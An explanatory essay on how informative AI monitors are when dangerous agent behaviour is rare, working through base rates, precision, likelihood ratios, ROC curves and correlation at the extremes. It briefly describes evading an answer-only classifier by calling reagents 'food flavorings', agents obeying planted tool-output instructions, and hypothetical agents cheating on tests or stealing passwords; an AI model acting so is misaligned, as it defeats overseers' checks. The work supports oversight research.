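# How Much Monitors Reveal About Rare Dangerous AI Behaviour

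## What does it mean for a monitor to be informative?

An AI monitor is a system that watches another AI system in use and raises an alarm when an action looks dangerous. AI companies use monitors because their models produce more than people can read. A language-model agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a browser or an email account and reading what they return. It can exchange dozens of messages in one task. The monitor picks out the few tasks that a person should review.

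*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people follow an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when the risk calls for it. It classes an automated warning system as supporting technology and leaves the judgement about when to step in to people. A monitor's value therefore depends on what the human overseer learns from it. That is limited because the dangerous action may be very rare, and because the monitor responds to signs that are only partly correlated with it.

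Three kinds of monitor are common. The first is a language model that reads transcripts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in this role. Each was given a task and another model's response, and had to judge whether the response contained misbehaviour.

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe costs very little. Using a second language model of similar ability as the monitor could double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). This work led Google DeepMind to deploy probes against cyber attacks.

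Other classifiers check the prompt as it arrives or the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could evade a classifier that saw only the answer, for instance by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Anthropic's newer classifier reads the answer together with the prompt.

### Sessions, scores and thresholds

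The target behaviour is the dangerous action the overseer wants to know about, such as an agent mailing stolen passwords to an outsider. A session is one complete run of an agent, and the base rate $p$ is the share of sessions that contain the target behaviour.

The choice of the session as the unit matters because a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate could be tolerable if that means 5% of harmless sessions, but useless if it means 5% of harmless steps. Many monitors judge an agent step by step, so they have many chances to raise a false alarm in a single session. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) considers a monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, a harmless session of ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of twenty steps has a 64% chance. If the errors tend to fall in the same sessions,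 the chance is lower, though never below 5%.

Most monitors first produce a suspicion score, then raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the score runs from 1 to 10 and is the mean of several readings by the same monitor. The choice of threshold depends largely on the review budget, which is the number or share of sessions that people or a costly second monitor can examine.

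Treating a whole session as either "alarm" or "silence" leaves out timing. Nobody can undo a data theft, so Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first alarm comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. The arithmetic below ignores timing, so it slightly overrates monitors.

### Four counts

Suppose that a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions and that 10 of them contain the target behaviour. Its monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the sessions with the behaviour and in 0.1% of the sessions without it. These are the counts to expect, rounded to whole sessions:

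| | Target behaviour present | Target behaviour absent | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 true alarms | 1,000 false alarms | 1,009 |
| Silence | 1 miss | 998,990 correct silences | 998,991 |
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate is the probability of an alarm when the target behaviour is present, here 9 out of 10, or 0.9. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the behaviour is absent, here 1,000 out of 999,990, or 0.001. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 9 out of 1,009.

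Detection rate and false-alarm rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, so they stay the same if the behaviour becomes more common, provided that the sessions within each column stay of the same kind. Precision is calculated from both columns, so it changes with the base rate. This makes precision on a benchmark easy to misread. The test set of Yang and colleagues has 1,505 cases of misbehaviour and 1,505 benign ones, which is a sensible design for measuring detection and false-alarm rates. On a set with that balance, the monitor in the table would have a precision of 99.9%, compared with less than 1% in the million sessions.

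Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark. They therefore avoid the F1 score, a popular summary that combines precision with recall, and report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate below 10%. This is the right way to report the result, but 10% is a high limit. It would mean about 100,000 false alarms in the million sessions.

### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold catches more of the target behaviour but produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. Kallner (2017), in *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, traces the curve to radar work before and during the Second World War, when the problem was to tell real objects from false blips.

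The curve starts in the lower left corner, where the threshold is too high for any session to trigger an alarm, and ends in the upper right, where it is so low that every session does. A monitor that guesses at random has a curve that follows the diagonal between these corners, while a good monitor's curve rises steeply towards the upper left.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen session with the target behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen session without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But an overseer has to work at one threshold, and the area averages over all of them, including many that would flag more sessions than any review team could handle. For the monitor in the table, only the first thousandth of the horizontal axis matters.

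Gao used a probe on an agent as a monitor, to predict whether the agent would carry out a planted instruction it had just read in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases, so this result doesn't measure the detection rate precisely, but it does show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm.

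### Updating on an alarm

The overseer starts with some belief about a session, which before any other evidence is the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the belief the overseer should hold after an alarm or no alarm. The rule is simplest when written in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3.

Write $T$ for "the session contains the target behaviour" and $A$ for "the monitor raised an alarm". By Bayes' theorem the probability of $T$ given $A$ is $P(T)\,P(A \mid T)/P(A)$. The probability of "not $T$" given $A$ has the same form and the same denominator, so dividing one by the other makes $P(A)$ disappear:

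$$\frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(\text{not } T \mid A)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid \text{not } T)}$$

The posterior odds that the target behaviour is present equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is when the behaviour is present than when it is absent. For an alarm, the ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For no alarm, it is the miss rate (one minus the detection rate) divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. An observation with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

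As an example of a common behaviour, suppose that coding agents cheat on their tests in a quarter of all sessions, and that a monitor has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, the rates Kallner uses in a medical example. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the odds of cheating from 1/3 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which lowers the odds from 1/3 to 1/24, a probability of 4%.

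Counting sessions gives the same answer. Of 1,000 sessions, 250 contain cheating. The monitor raises an alarm on 225 of these and on 150 of the 750 honest sessions, so 225 of the 375 alarms, or 60%, come from sessions with cheating. The rule works only with odds, because multiplying the 25% probability by 4.5 would give an impossible 112.5%.

Kallner reports that a positive diagnosis in medicine commonly requires a test with a likelihood ratio of at least 3. The monitor in the million sessions has a ratio of 900, but most of its alarms are still false because the prior odds are 1 to 99,999.

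### Three meanings of "informative"

People who call a monitor informative may mean that a single alarm changes the overseer's beliefs a lot, that the monitor changes those beliefs a lot on average, counting both the times it raises an alarm and the times it doesn't, or that it helps the overseer make better decisions. A monitor can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Even for a single alarm, there is more than one way to measure the change in probability. In the cheating example, an alarm raises the probability by 35 percentage points, multiplies it by 2.4 and multiplies the odds by 4.5. The choice of measure can change which of two hypotheses the same evidence appears to support more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* gives an example in which an exam result bears on two hypotheses about the courses a student has taken. The result supports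 one hypothesis slightly more by the ratio of probabilities (1.88 against 1.42), but supports the other far more by the ratio of odds (106.2 against 2.16). For rare behaviour, these two ratios nearly agree as long as the probability stays small after the alarm, because small probabilities and their odds are almost equal.

A single monitor result should be measured by how far it shifts the overseer's belief, not by how much more certain the overseer becomes. Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2022), in *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement*, recount a dispute that began in 1990, when Asch and colleagues considered a test result that raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 90%. A doctor is exactly as uncertain at 90% as at 10%, so the result provides no information if information is measured as the reduction in uncertainty. Asch and colleagues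 blamed information theory, but Benish later argued, more convincingly, that the information in a single result should be measured as the distance between the old belief and the new one.

Averaged over all sessions, the increases and decreases in belief balance. In the cheating example, 37.5% of sessions trigger an alarm, which raises belief by 35 points, and 62.5% pass in silence, which lowers it by 21 points. The average movement is about 26 points, half of it upward and half downward. The two halves are equal because an overseer who expected to be more suspicious after looking at the monitor should already be more suspicious.

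On average, the overseer becomes more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, prove that for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement of belief equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, where movement is the squared change in probability $q$ and uncertainty is $q(1-q)$. Here both are 0.0735, even though an alarm alone increases uncertainty from 0.1875 to 0.24. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, calculates a similar average in bits by weighting the information from each possible result by that result's probability.

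The share of sessions with an alarm is $p$ times the detection rate plus $(1-p)$ times the false-alarm rate. When the behaviour is rare, $p$ is tiny, so this share is roughly the false-alarm rate, and companies have to keep that rate low. Cunningham and colleagues report that their classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so 1,999 of every 2,000 exchanges raised no alarm.

Of the million sessions, 998,991 are silent, so they get 99.9% of the weight in any average over sessions. In each of them, the overseer was already almost sure that nothing was wrong, so its belief that something was wrong could fall only slightly. The 1,009 alarms still account for half of the total movement in belief, because the rises and falls balance as before, but the total averages only about 0.002 percentage points per session. The average can therefore be low even when each alarm moves belief a great deal.

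A monitor can change the overseer's beliefs without improving its decisions. In the earlier example, agents cheat in a quarter of sessions. If stopping a session is worthwhile whenever the probability of cheating exceeds 50%, the overseer stops nothing without the monitor. With the monitor, the overseer stops the sessions that trigger an alarm, where the probability of cheating is 60%, and lets the rest run, where it is 4%. But if the harm is grave enough to justify stopping at anything above 2%, the overseer stops every session with or without the monitor, even though the monitor changes the overseer's beliefs just as much.

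Measures of information leave out this difference by design. Benish points out that they depend only on probabilities, so the news that a patient with even chances has died contains as much information as the news that a coin came up heads. When Good and Card first applied information theory to medical diagnosis in 1971, they aimed for the best expected outcome for the patient, costs included. Casagrande and colleagues recount that they proposed measures of information as stand-ins, called "quasi-utilities", because the real utilities are hard to estimate. These stand-ins are reasonable for comparing monitors when nobody can quantify the harms and costs, but they can't show that an overseer would have done the same thing anyway.

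## What do an alarm and a silence tell when the behaviour is rare?

The monitor's likelihood ratio is 900, so in the million sessions an alarm raises the odds of the target behaviour from 1/99,999 to about 1/111. The probability rises from 0.001% to 0.9%, which matches the 9 true alarms out of 1,009. After an alarm, the overseer should consider the target behaviour about 900 times as likely as before, but should still think the session is very probably harmless.

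Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.999, or about 0.1, so it lowers the probability that a session is harmful about tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. An overseer who was 99.999% sure that the session was harmless is now 99.9999% sure. Even with a broken monitor that never raised an alarm, 99.999% of the sessions without an alarm would be harmless. A company that reports how rarely such sessions turn out to be harmful is therefore mostly reporting the base rate.

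### Why false alarms set the limit

With $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the formula for precision is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Half of the alarms are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens when $f = pd/(1-p)$. In the million sessions that is 9 in a million, about 110 times lower than the monitor's actual rate of 1 in 1,000. The table shows the precision at several false-alarm rates, for three detection rates:

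| False-alarm rate | Detection rate 0.5 | Detection rate 0.9 | Detection rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 83% | 90% | 91% |

Raising the detection rate from 0.9 to a perfect 1 raises the odds that an alarm is true by only a ninth. Each tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate raises those odds tenfold, with no similar limit on the total gain. The detection rate still matters because it determines how many of the 10 cases the overseer could learn about.

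Some monitors can't reach a very low false-alarm rate at any threshold. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a monitor's scores take only a few values, its false-alarm rate can't fall below the share of harmless sessions that get the highest score. If 1 harmless session in 1,000 scores 10 out of 10, the company can't get the rate below 0.001 without setting the threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm.

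The base rate matters as much as the false-alarm rate. If 100 of the million sessions contained the behaviour, the same monitor would have a precision of 8%, and if only one did, 0.09%. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis, found that the algorithms' positive predictions had likelihood ratios of 6 to 10. The precision these ratios give depends on the population and the outcome being predicted. For suicide in the general population, with a base rate of 0.01% a year, it is 0.06% to 0.10%. For suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, with a base rate of 2%, it is 11% to 17%. For repeated self-harm in the same kind of patient, with a base rate of 16%, it is 53% to 66%.

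### The base-rate fallacy

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm only by the quality of the monitor and ignore how rare the behaviour is. A standard example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Psychologists encountered this problem long before computer scientists did. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to show the limits on predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse the probability of a sign given a diagnosis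 with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. An overseer would make the same mistake by reading the monitor's detection rate of 0.9 as a 90% chance that an alarm is true.

Meehl and Rosen demanded that a psychological test produce more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that nobody could check this for most published tests, because authors almost never reported the base rates.

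The monitor in the million sessions falls far short of their requirement. An overseer who treats every alarm as real makes 1,001 mistakes (1,000 false alarms and one miss). An overseer with no monitor who calls every session harmless makes 10. Each true alarm removes a mistake and each false alarm adds one, so a monitor meets the requirement only if more than half of its alarms are true.

But this way of counting treats a wasted review and a missed theft as equally bad. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, as a measure for security tools on similar grounds. Almost all the correct judgements are silences, and he gives those no value.

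### Axelsson's analysis of intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought the argument to computer security. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in, much as an AI monitor reads an agent's transcript.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records, or 1 in 50,000, show traces of an intrusion. One security officer, probably with other duties, handles the alarms.

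A day's records can be grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of these events are intrusions. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 then produces one false alarm a day. If it catches both intrusions, two of its three alarms are true, a precision of 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 0.7, precision is 58%. If the site instead tolerates 100 false alarms a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even with perfect detection.

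Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. The number of false alarms should be compared with the number of intrusions the system can be expected to find, not with the number of harmless events. In the million sessions, there are 1,000 false alarms and 9 true ones. The reassuring figure of 0.1% comes from comparing the false alarms with the 999,990 harmless sessions instead.

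In a longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. At his base rate, only about 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be true. The best of the detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting his requirement, but he doubted that the test results would hold in real use.

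The arithmetic is sound, but the requirement rests on a guess about how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments on security staff to draw on, so he relied on research about operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested to him that even if only half of all alarms were false, that would be too many.

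### Test sets full of attacks

Researchers still mostly test detectors for AI agents where the target behaviour is common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

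Abbasi and colleagues then trained their own detectors and calculated how precise they would be if attacks were rare. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% were attacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

The result also depended on the kind of harmless session. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary ones but 39% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacked ones. With 2% of sessions attacked, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A false-alarm rate is therefore an average over a mix of harmless work, and a company whose agents do a lot of legitimate work that looks suspicious, such as security testing, should expect a higher rate.

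Some researchers now correct their precision figures for the base rate, which takes one line of arithmetic. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for detecting failed agent runs, on a test set in which 87% of runs had failed. It then recalculates precision at lower failure rates for one detector, which catches 63.2% of failed runs and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Precision falls to 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and to 0.06 if 1% do.

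A balanced test set can even make a useless monitor look good. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from an agent's early steps that it will go on to do something unethical, and pairs every unethical run with an ethical one. A small general-purpose model, Qwen3-0.6B, got an F1 score of 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same score a monitor would get by flagging every run. The three specialised safety models in the comparison averaged only between 0.175 and 0.261. Flagging everything in the million sessions would give an F1 score of 0.00002.

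### Sessions, actions and packets

All the rates in the running example are per session. Suppose instead that the false-alarm rate of 0.001 applies to each of 200 actions in a session, and that one alarm is enough to flag the session. If errors are independent across actions, the false-alarm rate per session is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%, giving roughly 181,000 false alarms in the million sessions. The likelihood ratio of an alarm drops from 900 to about 5, and precision to about 0.005%, or one true alarm in 20,000.

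Counting actions instead of sessions gives nearly the same precision. The million sessions contain 200 million actions, of which 10 are harmful if each bad session contains one. The monitor catches 9 of these and raises about 200,000 false alarms, so its precision is again slightly under 0.005%. Combining the base rate per session with the false-alarm rate per action would wrongly give a precision of 0.9%, almost 200 times too high. To keep the false-alarm rate per session at 0.001, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 5 in a million per action.

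The same ambiguity runs through Axelsson's example. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day if the detector judges events, but ten if it judges single records. For a detector that misses nothing, precision is 66% either way, because it raises two true alarms a day when judging events and 20 when judging records. But those 20 alarms come from only two intrusions, so the officer has ten false leads to follow for every two real ones. Axelsson acknowledged that he had "somewhat skirted" the matter by fixing the unit at ten records.

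Erbacher's update of Axelsson shows how much the choice of unit can affect a result. He considered a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets (the small pieces in which data travel) an hour, and a detector that raises a false alarm on 0.37% of them. This produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the company would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. The estimate assumes that analysts check each flagged packet separately, but many packets belong to the same connection and could be checked together. Erbacher notes that judging whole connections is less of a problem. His figure is therefore a good argument against raising alarms per packet, but it is weaker evidence against the detectors.

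Published false-alarm rates per session are often high for AI agents. Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor uses a language model to check, after each step, whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user didn't set. It flags a session if it flags any step. When Abbasi and colleagues ran it on an open model, it flagged 17% of harmless sessions on one benchmark and 22% on another. On a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 4% on the first benchmark and 31% on the second. The open model's AUROC on the first benchmark was 0.93, so the monitor ranked sessions well. Yet its precision would be only about 10% if 2% of sessions were attacked, and about 0.005% at the base rate of the million sessions.

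### Is a monitor with low precision useless?

A monitor whose alarms are 99% false can still be worth having if it helps the overseer find far more cases than they would without it. An overseer who reads the 1,009 sessions with an alarm will find 9 cases, while one who reads 1,009 of the million sessions at random will find 0.01 on average. Finding 9 cases without the monitor would mean reading about 900,000 sessions. Sessions with an alarm contain the target behaviour about 900 times as often as sessions in general, and this ratio matters more than precision for deciding what to examine first.

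One model can have higher precision than another but concentrate cases less. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* describes a model that predicts suicidal behaviour among patients with multiple sclerosis. At one threshold its precision is 2%, more than twice that of the AI monitor. But 0.7% of all the patients showed such behaviour, so the model concentrates the cases less than threefold. Its alarms are much weaker evidence than the monitor's, and its precision is higher only because the behaviour it predicts is much more common.

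A fixed standard such as 50% precision gets much harder to meet as the behaviour gets rarer. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* calculates that if 1% of people have an outcome, 50% precision requires the flagged people to be at least 50 times as likely as the rest to have it. In the million sessions, those with an alarm are about 8,900 times as likely as those without one to contain the target behaviour. By the same formula, 50% precision at the same detection rate would require a factor of about 500,000, and few people would call a monitor useless for falling short of that.

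Psychologists had a similar dispute about tests for job applicants. In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*, Martin and Terris defended their view, which Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel had criticised, that high false-positive rates are a good argument against a valid test in some situations but generally not in hiring. Martin and Terris seem right, at least where an employer has more applicants than posts, because the employer must turn most people down with or without a test, so the test only has to improve the choice. A review team that can read 1,009 sessions is in a similar position. Nearly all the sessions it reads will be harmless whichever ones it picks, but the monitor improves the selection.

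The argument fails when an alarm triggers something drastic. A company that automatically cut off every flagged agent would stop 1,000 harmless sessions to stop 9 harmful ones. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from this dilemma and proposes waiting for a calculated time after an alarm before acting on it. In simulations, a simplified version of this rule did better than common alternatives such as acting only after a set number of alarms. For AI agents, waiting makes sense only if the harm can still be prevented or undone afterwards. An overseer can also send the flagged sessions to a second, more expensive monitor before anyone reads them.

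Concentrating the cases also helps only if the reviewer recognises a real one on reading it. The reviewer has to go through about 112 alarms for each of the 9 real cases, and whether that is practical depends on how much work each review takes. Erbacher objects that nobody has validated the claim, often made by defenders of noisy detectors, that most false alarms are trivial and analysts can dismiss them at a glance. He wants researchers to study false alarms as closely as true ones, to learn what kinds there are and how easily reviewers can discard them. His objection is fair, because 1,000 false alarms that a reviewer can dismiss in seconds are a much smaller burden than 1,000 that look just like the 9 real cases.

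## What does imperfect correlation with the target cost?

People often measure how well a monitor tracks the target behaviour by the correlation between the two. This can mislead for alarms on rare behaviour, because the correlation changes with the base rate even when the monitor stays the same.

### The phi coefficient

Statisticians call the correlation between two yes-or-no variables phi. It is 1 if alarms and the target behaviour always occur together, and 0 if an alarm is equally likely whether or not the behaviour occurs.

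To calculate it, give each session a 1 if it contains the target behaviour and a 0 if it doesn't, and do the same for alarms. A correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Let $a$ be the share of sessions with an alarm, $pd + (1-p)f$. The covariance is the share of sessions with both the behaviour and an alarm, minus the share one would expect if the two were unrelated. That is $pd - pa$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)(d-f)$. The standard deviations are $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for the behaviour and $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$ for the alarm, so:

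$$\phi = (d-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}$$

The table applies this to the monitor with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001:

| Base rate | Phi | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.65 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.27 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% (the million sessions) | 0.09 | 0.9% |

Phi changes little as the base rate falls, until the base rate gets close to the false-alarm rate. Below that, phi falls with the square root of the base rate, so behaviour that is 100 times rarer gives a phi about 10 times lower. A developer who made a balanced benchmark more realistic by cutting the share of positive cases to 1% would still measure a phi of 0.90, which would still overestimate phi in deployment by a factor of ten.

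When the behaviour is rare, phi is roughly the square root of the product of the detection rate and precision, so very different monitors can have the same phi. A monitor that never raises a false alarm but catches only 1 case in 125 would also have a phi of 0.09 in the million sessions. It would find one case in every 12 or 13 million sessions, while the running monitor finds 9 in every million. Developers should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate instead of phi, because those two rates distinguish these monitors.

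### Choosing from the top of a score

The correlation between a monitor's suspicion score and the target is a different quantity from phi. To use it, we need a target that varies by degree, as the score does. Suppose every session has a severity, meaning how harmful the agent's conduct was, and the target behaviour is whatever happened in the 10 most severe of the million sessions.

Taylor and Russell (1939) worked out this case for hiring in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests in Selection*. They assumed that test scores and later job performance are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line with normally distributed scatter around it. Their tables give the proportion of those hired who turn out to be good, based on the correlation $r$ between score and performance, the share of applicants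 who would do the job well, and the share the employer hires.

If half of the applicants would do well and the employer hires the top tenth on a test that has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, 84% of those hired will do well, compared with 50% without the test. If only a tenth of the applicants would do well, the same test and hiring rate give 32%, compared with 10% without the test. Taylor and Russell wanted to show that a test with a modest correlation can be very useful to an employer who can be selective.

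The same model applies to an overseer who can review only 1,000 of the million sessions. If the monitor's score has a correlation of 0.5 with severity, the 1,000 highest-scoring sessions will contain on average 1.6 of the 10 worst. That average rises to 3.1 with a correlation of 0.6, 9 with 0.85, and 9.8 with 0.9. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain 0.01 on average.

A correlation of 0.85 therefore reproduces the running monitor, which flags about 1,000 sessions and catches 9 of the 10 cases. The same monitor has a phi of 0.09. Both figures are correct, since the correlation describes the score across all sessions and phi describes the alarm, but seen separately they would give very different impressions of the monitor.

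### Why the link weakens at the extreme

A budget of 1,000 sessions for 10 cases is generous. Suppose instead that the overseer can examine only as many sessions as there are cases. The question is then what share of the most severe $p$ of sessions also falls in the top $p$ of scores. The exact values for jointly normal variables are:

| $p$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 69% |
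| 1 in 1,000 | 5.4% | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 30% |

If the scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the target, the 10 highest-scoring of the million sessions would include 3 of the 10 worst. With a correlation of 0.5, they would include only 0.1 of the 10 worst on average.

The highest scores can miss the worst sessions because there are so many less severe ones. A score is partly severity and partly noise, so a session can reach the top by being extremely severe, or by being fairly severe with a lot of noise in its favour. To be among the 10 worst in a million, a session must lie about 4.3 standard deviations above average in severity. With a correlation of 0.5, a session at that boundary has an expected score only 2.1 standard deviations above average. It would need a lot of favourable noise to reach the top 10 scores, and some of the thousands of milder sessions will have more.

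The share keeps falling towards zero as $p$ gets smaller, for any correlation below 1. Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, gave the general condition for this. As Mardia (1964) restates it, the probability that both variables exceed a high level, divided by the probability that one of them does, must tend to zero as the level rises. Jointly normal variables meet this condition.

How fast the share falls depends on the correlation. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (2016) gives the order of the joint probability: the chance that a session is in the top $p$ on both measures shrinks roughly as $p^{2/(1+r)}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the share:

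$$\text{share} \approx p^{\,(1-r)/(1+r)}$$

This leaves out a slowly changing factor, so it is a guide to how fast the share falls, not to the values in the table. With $r = 0.5$ the exponent is 1/3, so making the cases 100 times rarer should cut the share by a factor of 4.6. The table shows cuts by factors of 6.0 and then 5.3, approaching that limit. With $r = 0.9$ the exponent is 1/19, so the share falls much more slowly.

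The share of the worst sessions that the overseer finds can be far better than chance even as it tends to zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the overseer finds only 1% of the worst 1 in 100,000 sessions, but picking at random would find 0.001%. The advantage over chance grows from about 3 times at 1 in 10 to about 1,000 times at 1 in 100,000. Reviewing more sessions also recovers much of the loss if the correlation is high. Reading 1,000 sessions instead of 10 raises the number of cases found from 3 to 9.8 with a correlation of 0.9, but only from 0.1 to 1.6 with a correlation of 0.5.

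### Kinds of dependence that hold up

The share falls to zero because the variables are assumed to be jointly normal, and it need not do so under other assumptions. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* defines the tail dependence coefficient as the limit of the share in the table as $p$ goes to zero. This limit is positive for two variables that jointly follow Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. With four degrees of freedom, which makes the tails quite heavy, the share levels off at about 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and about 63% for 0.9.

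Student's t behaves this way because a common factor occasionally makes both variables large at once. Something similar could happen with an AI agent if the worst sessions are also the most conspicuous. An agent that deletes a company's database leaves a record that is hard to mistake for anything else, and a monitor may score that session higher than noise could push a harmless one.

The share also doesn't fall if the monitor detects the act itself. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a known password leaves the company's network doesn't depend on severe sessions generally looking suspicious, so its detection rate can stay the same however rare such theft becomes.

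Severity may not be a continuum. Password theft may differ in kind from the careless mistakes that make up most bad sessions. If so, the normal model is of little use, and the overseer is better off with a detection rate measured on password theft. But anyone who measures a correlation on ordinary sessions and expects it to hold for the worst ones is assuming a continuum, and even under that assumption, the normal model predicts that the monitor will find a smaller share of the worst sessions.

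### How weather forecasters met the problem

In 1884 Finley, of the US Army's Signal Service, published the results of his tornado forecasts. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed 23 tornadoes, and correctly forecast no tornado 2,680 times. Stephenson, a statistician of weather and climate, recounts that 96.6% of the forecasts were therefore correct. A forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

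Finley's forecasts were nevertheless informative. They predicted 55% of the tornadoes with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, so a tornado forecast had a likelihood ratio of 21. The phi correlation between forecasts and tornadoes was 0.38. Gilbert replied to Finley in the same year with two scores that give less credit, or none, for correctly forecasting no tornado. The first, now called the threat score, is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms, and Finley's was 0.23. The second adjusts the threat score for hits that would occur by chance.

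Meteorologists used these scores for more than a century, but *The extreme dependency score* (Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, 2008) showed that both go to zero for almost any realistic forecasting system as the event gets rarer. This gives the false impression that nobody can forecast rare events with skill. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of an alarm with and without the event, instead goes to infinity for any system that does better than chance at the extreme, suggesting that skill grows without limit.

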